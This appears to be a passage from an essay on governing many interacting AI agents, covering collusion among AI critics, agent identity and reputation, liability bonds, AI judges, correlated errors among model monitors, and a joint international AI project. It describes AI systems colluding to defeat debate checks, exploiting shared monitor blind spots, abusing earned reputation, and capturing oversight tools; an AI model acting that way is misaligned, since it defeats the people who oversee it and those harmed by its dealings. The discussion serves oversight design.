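The usual objection is that systems far more intelligent than humans would find a way to cooperate that their designers had not thought of. They might not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler replies that collusion is not inevitable. Designers choose what each system knows and what it gains, and a system that answers one question and then stops would gain little from a plan that takes months.

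His argument is much stronger for a large set of narrow systems than for two general ones that debate in front of a human, where a single agreement to collude would defeat the check. It also requires that critics can prove their accusations to humans. Developers are moving away from his conditions by training agents to work in teams, letting them keep notes, and running thousands of copies of one model. His approach would probably work best for a few critical decisions, where the extra cost and delay are easiest to justify.

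### Identity and reputation

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and come home with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face similar choices without the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people. They call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if aligning each agent separately doesn't make the group's behaviour predictable.

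Punishing the ten boats requires knowing which boats they were. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a central directory that ties every agent to a legal owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes identities that an agent or its owner controls, with no central authority. A central directory makes it easier to find the person responsible, but whoever controls it can exclude anyone from the market. Without a directory, a dishonest agent can more easily discard its name and start again. One person could also create thousands of agents to claim thousands of shares of some benefit. Schemes that scan irises or map social connections could prevent this by checking that each claim comes from a different human.

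Reputation gives agents a reason to keep the same identity. A marketplace could sign a digital certificate after each honest sale, and later buyers could check the signature. But an agent could make a thousand honest $10 sales and then use its good name to steal $50,000. An owner could also replace the model behind the name, and the new model would inherit trust it had not earned. Certificates would therefore have to record the model and the size of each sale, and large sales would need further protection.

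### Liability

A victim usually needs someone to sue, and Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) describes a gap in liability when an AI agent's owner is hidden or the agent has no owner. One response is to treat a group of agents as a single legal body, like a company. Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, discusses this idea in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026).

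Declaring a swarm of agents a legal person would achieve little if nobody had to answer for it. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that companies, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders. Under the law, those people can be found, questioned and replaced.

Another option is to collect the penalty beforehand. Eric Alston proposes bonds for agents whose owners are beyond the reach of the courts, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). A bond deters misconduct if its value, multiplied by the chance of detection, is greater than the gain. If cheating earns $1,000 and overseers catch one cheat in ten, the bond has to exceed $10,000. Bonds that large would keep small traders out of the market. A bond also wouldn't deter an agent that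 expected to take over the world, since nobody could enforce the penalty if it succeeded.

Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) explains that trading systems with different owners can each act lawfully and still endanger a market because they rely on the same models. Existing UK and EU law covers much of this conduct, but does not clearly cover a crowd that forms unexpectedly. In such cases, limiting how many firms use the same model might help more than a lawsuit.

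### Judges, auditors and courts

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) want institutions with fixed roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, an AI system at a labour department could audit a company's hiring software, and one serving the courts could check whether another branch of government had respected the constitution.

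The claim that the role matters more than who fills it is doubtful for AI. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake itself. An AI judge could therefore be formally independent of an AI defendant and still share its errors.

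Agents may also act too fast for humans to keep up. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that AI overseers flag suspicious deals, automated tribunals freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases. If agents made ten million deals a day, the overseers flagged one in a thousand, and the tribunals settled 99% of those, humans would get 100 cases a day. In a crisis, when careful judgment matters most, a tenfold rise in the share of suspicious deals would leave them with 1,000. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also expects AI agents to use the courts. If filing a claim cost them almost nothing, they could overwhelm a court without breaking any law.

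Baronchelli thinks a few platforms will most likely govern their own agents tightly, while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He would judge the arrangement by whether a person harmed by many agents' dealings can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. A court could pass that test for a buyer who paid too much, but it could do nothing about a harm that killed the victims or removed the court's power.

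### Diversity and the number of systems to get right

Every kind of check works better if the checker and the agent have different weaknesses, but models from different companies may be more alike than they seem. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

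Such figures depend on what counts as independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply and some became slightly negative. But this correction can hide a weakness that all the models share. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, any question the models all got wrong looked hard, so the models seemed independent. The similarity reappeared when other companies' models were added. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that difficulty explained little of the growing similarity among more capable models.

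If every monitor misses an attack, the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the monitors share a flaw from training, a model with different training may catch the attack. If the attack is hard for any model of that ability to detect, adding another won't help, and it would be better to limit what the agents can access.

Developers also have to make every additional model safe. Suppose a developer can reduce the chance of a dangerous flaw to 2% by spending its whole testing budget on one model, or to 6% in each of four models by dividing the budget equally among them. If each of the four controls something dangerous, such as a laboratory that can make viruses, the chance that at least one is flawed is 22%. Suppose instead that the four models review plans, and a dangerous plan goes ahead only if all four are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of that is about one in 77,000,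 compared with 2% for a single reviewer. Adding a 1% chance of a flaw that affects all four would raise the chance that they all fail to about 1%.

Developers can therefore get most of the benefit by using different models as monitors, while giving dangerous access to as few models as possible and testing those the most. They might also train models to make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits of doing this without making each model less accurate.

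### A single international project

The opposite approach is for governments to build the most advanced AI together and forbid anyone else to build it. A joint project could put its whole safety budget into a few systems and delay a release without losing a race. But an error or a theft could affect everyone, and enforcing the ban would require inspectors with access to data centres around the world. If nobody could defy the project, it would be what Bostrom calls a singleton.

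States have found such arrangements hard to agree on. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. States have jointly run the physics laboratory CERN since 1954, but CERN does not have to prevent physics research elsewhere.

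Voting rules could make the project harder to capture. Suppose nine members vote on each major use of the AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of people who would misuse it. The chance that such people control at least five votes is about 1 in 1,100, and the chance that they control at least seven is about 1 in 330,000. But if each member also has an independent 10% chance of opposing a good proposal, requiring seven votes would block about 5% of good proposals, and requiring unanimity would block about 61%. The project could require many votes to start something dangerous and only two or three to stop it. Voting rules don't help much if one powerful country can pressure most of the members.

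Votes matter only if the project's AI obeys the result. *Law-Following AI* warns that government agents may be much more willing to follow unlawful orders if they are not designed to follow the law. The project's agents would therefore have to refuse orders that broke its charter, even from its director. Auditors would need their own staff, budget and AI models, and direct access to the project's computers. Employees would need a safe way to report misconduct to the member states. The member states should be able to shut down the computers without the director's help, and should practise doing so.

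A world of many agents would need similar protection for its directories, monitors and circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture these tools and use them as weapons. A captured market authority might still face independent companies and governments with powerful AI of their own, whereas a captured joint project would have no rival of comparable strength. The project's members could reduce this danger by having separate teams in different countries build rival models and audit one another's work, but they would then have to get more systems right and keep them from colluding.
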